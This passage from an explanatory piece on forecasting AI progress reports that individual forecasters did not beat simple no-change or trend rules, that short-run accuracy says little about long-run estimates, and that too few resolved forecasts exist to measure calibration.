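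The tournament also compared people with simple rules. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule. This weakens the case that pooled forecasts of compute contain more information than Epoch AI's trend line. However, the test was not specifically about AI, and many of its questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which favored the simple rules.

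Accuracy over a year or two is also weak evidence of who will be right in the long run. The survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030, which AI Futures Project notes "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI later did just as well on the benchmarks, so the results support later dates equally. In the tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks.

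Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts it would need to measure calibration. The gap is even wider for compute, because the most important forecasts have deadlines in the 2030s and nobody has yet scored one made more than a few years ahead. The tournament's next questions are due in 2030. One of them, on the cost of the largest AI experiment by then, will test scaling forecasts made eight years earlier.
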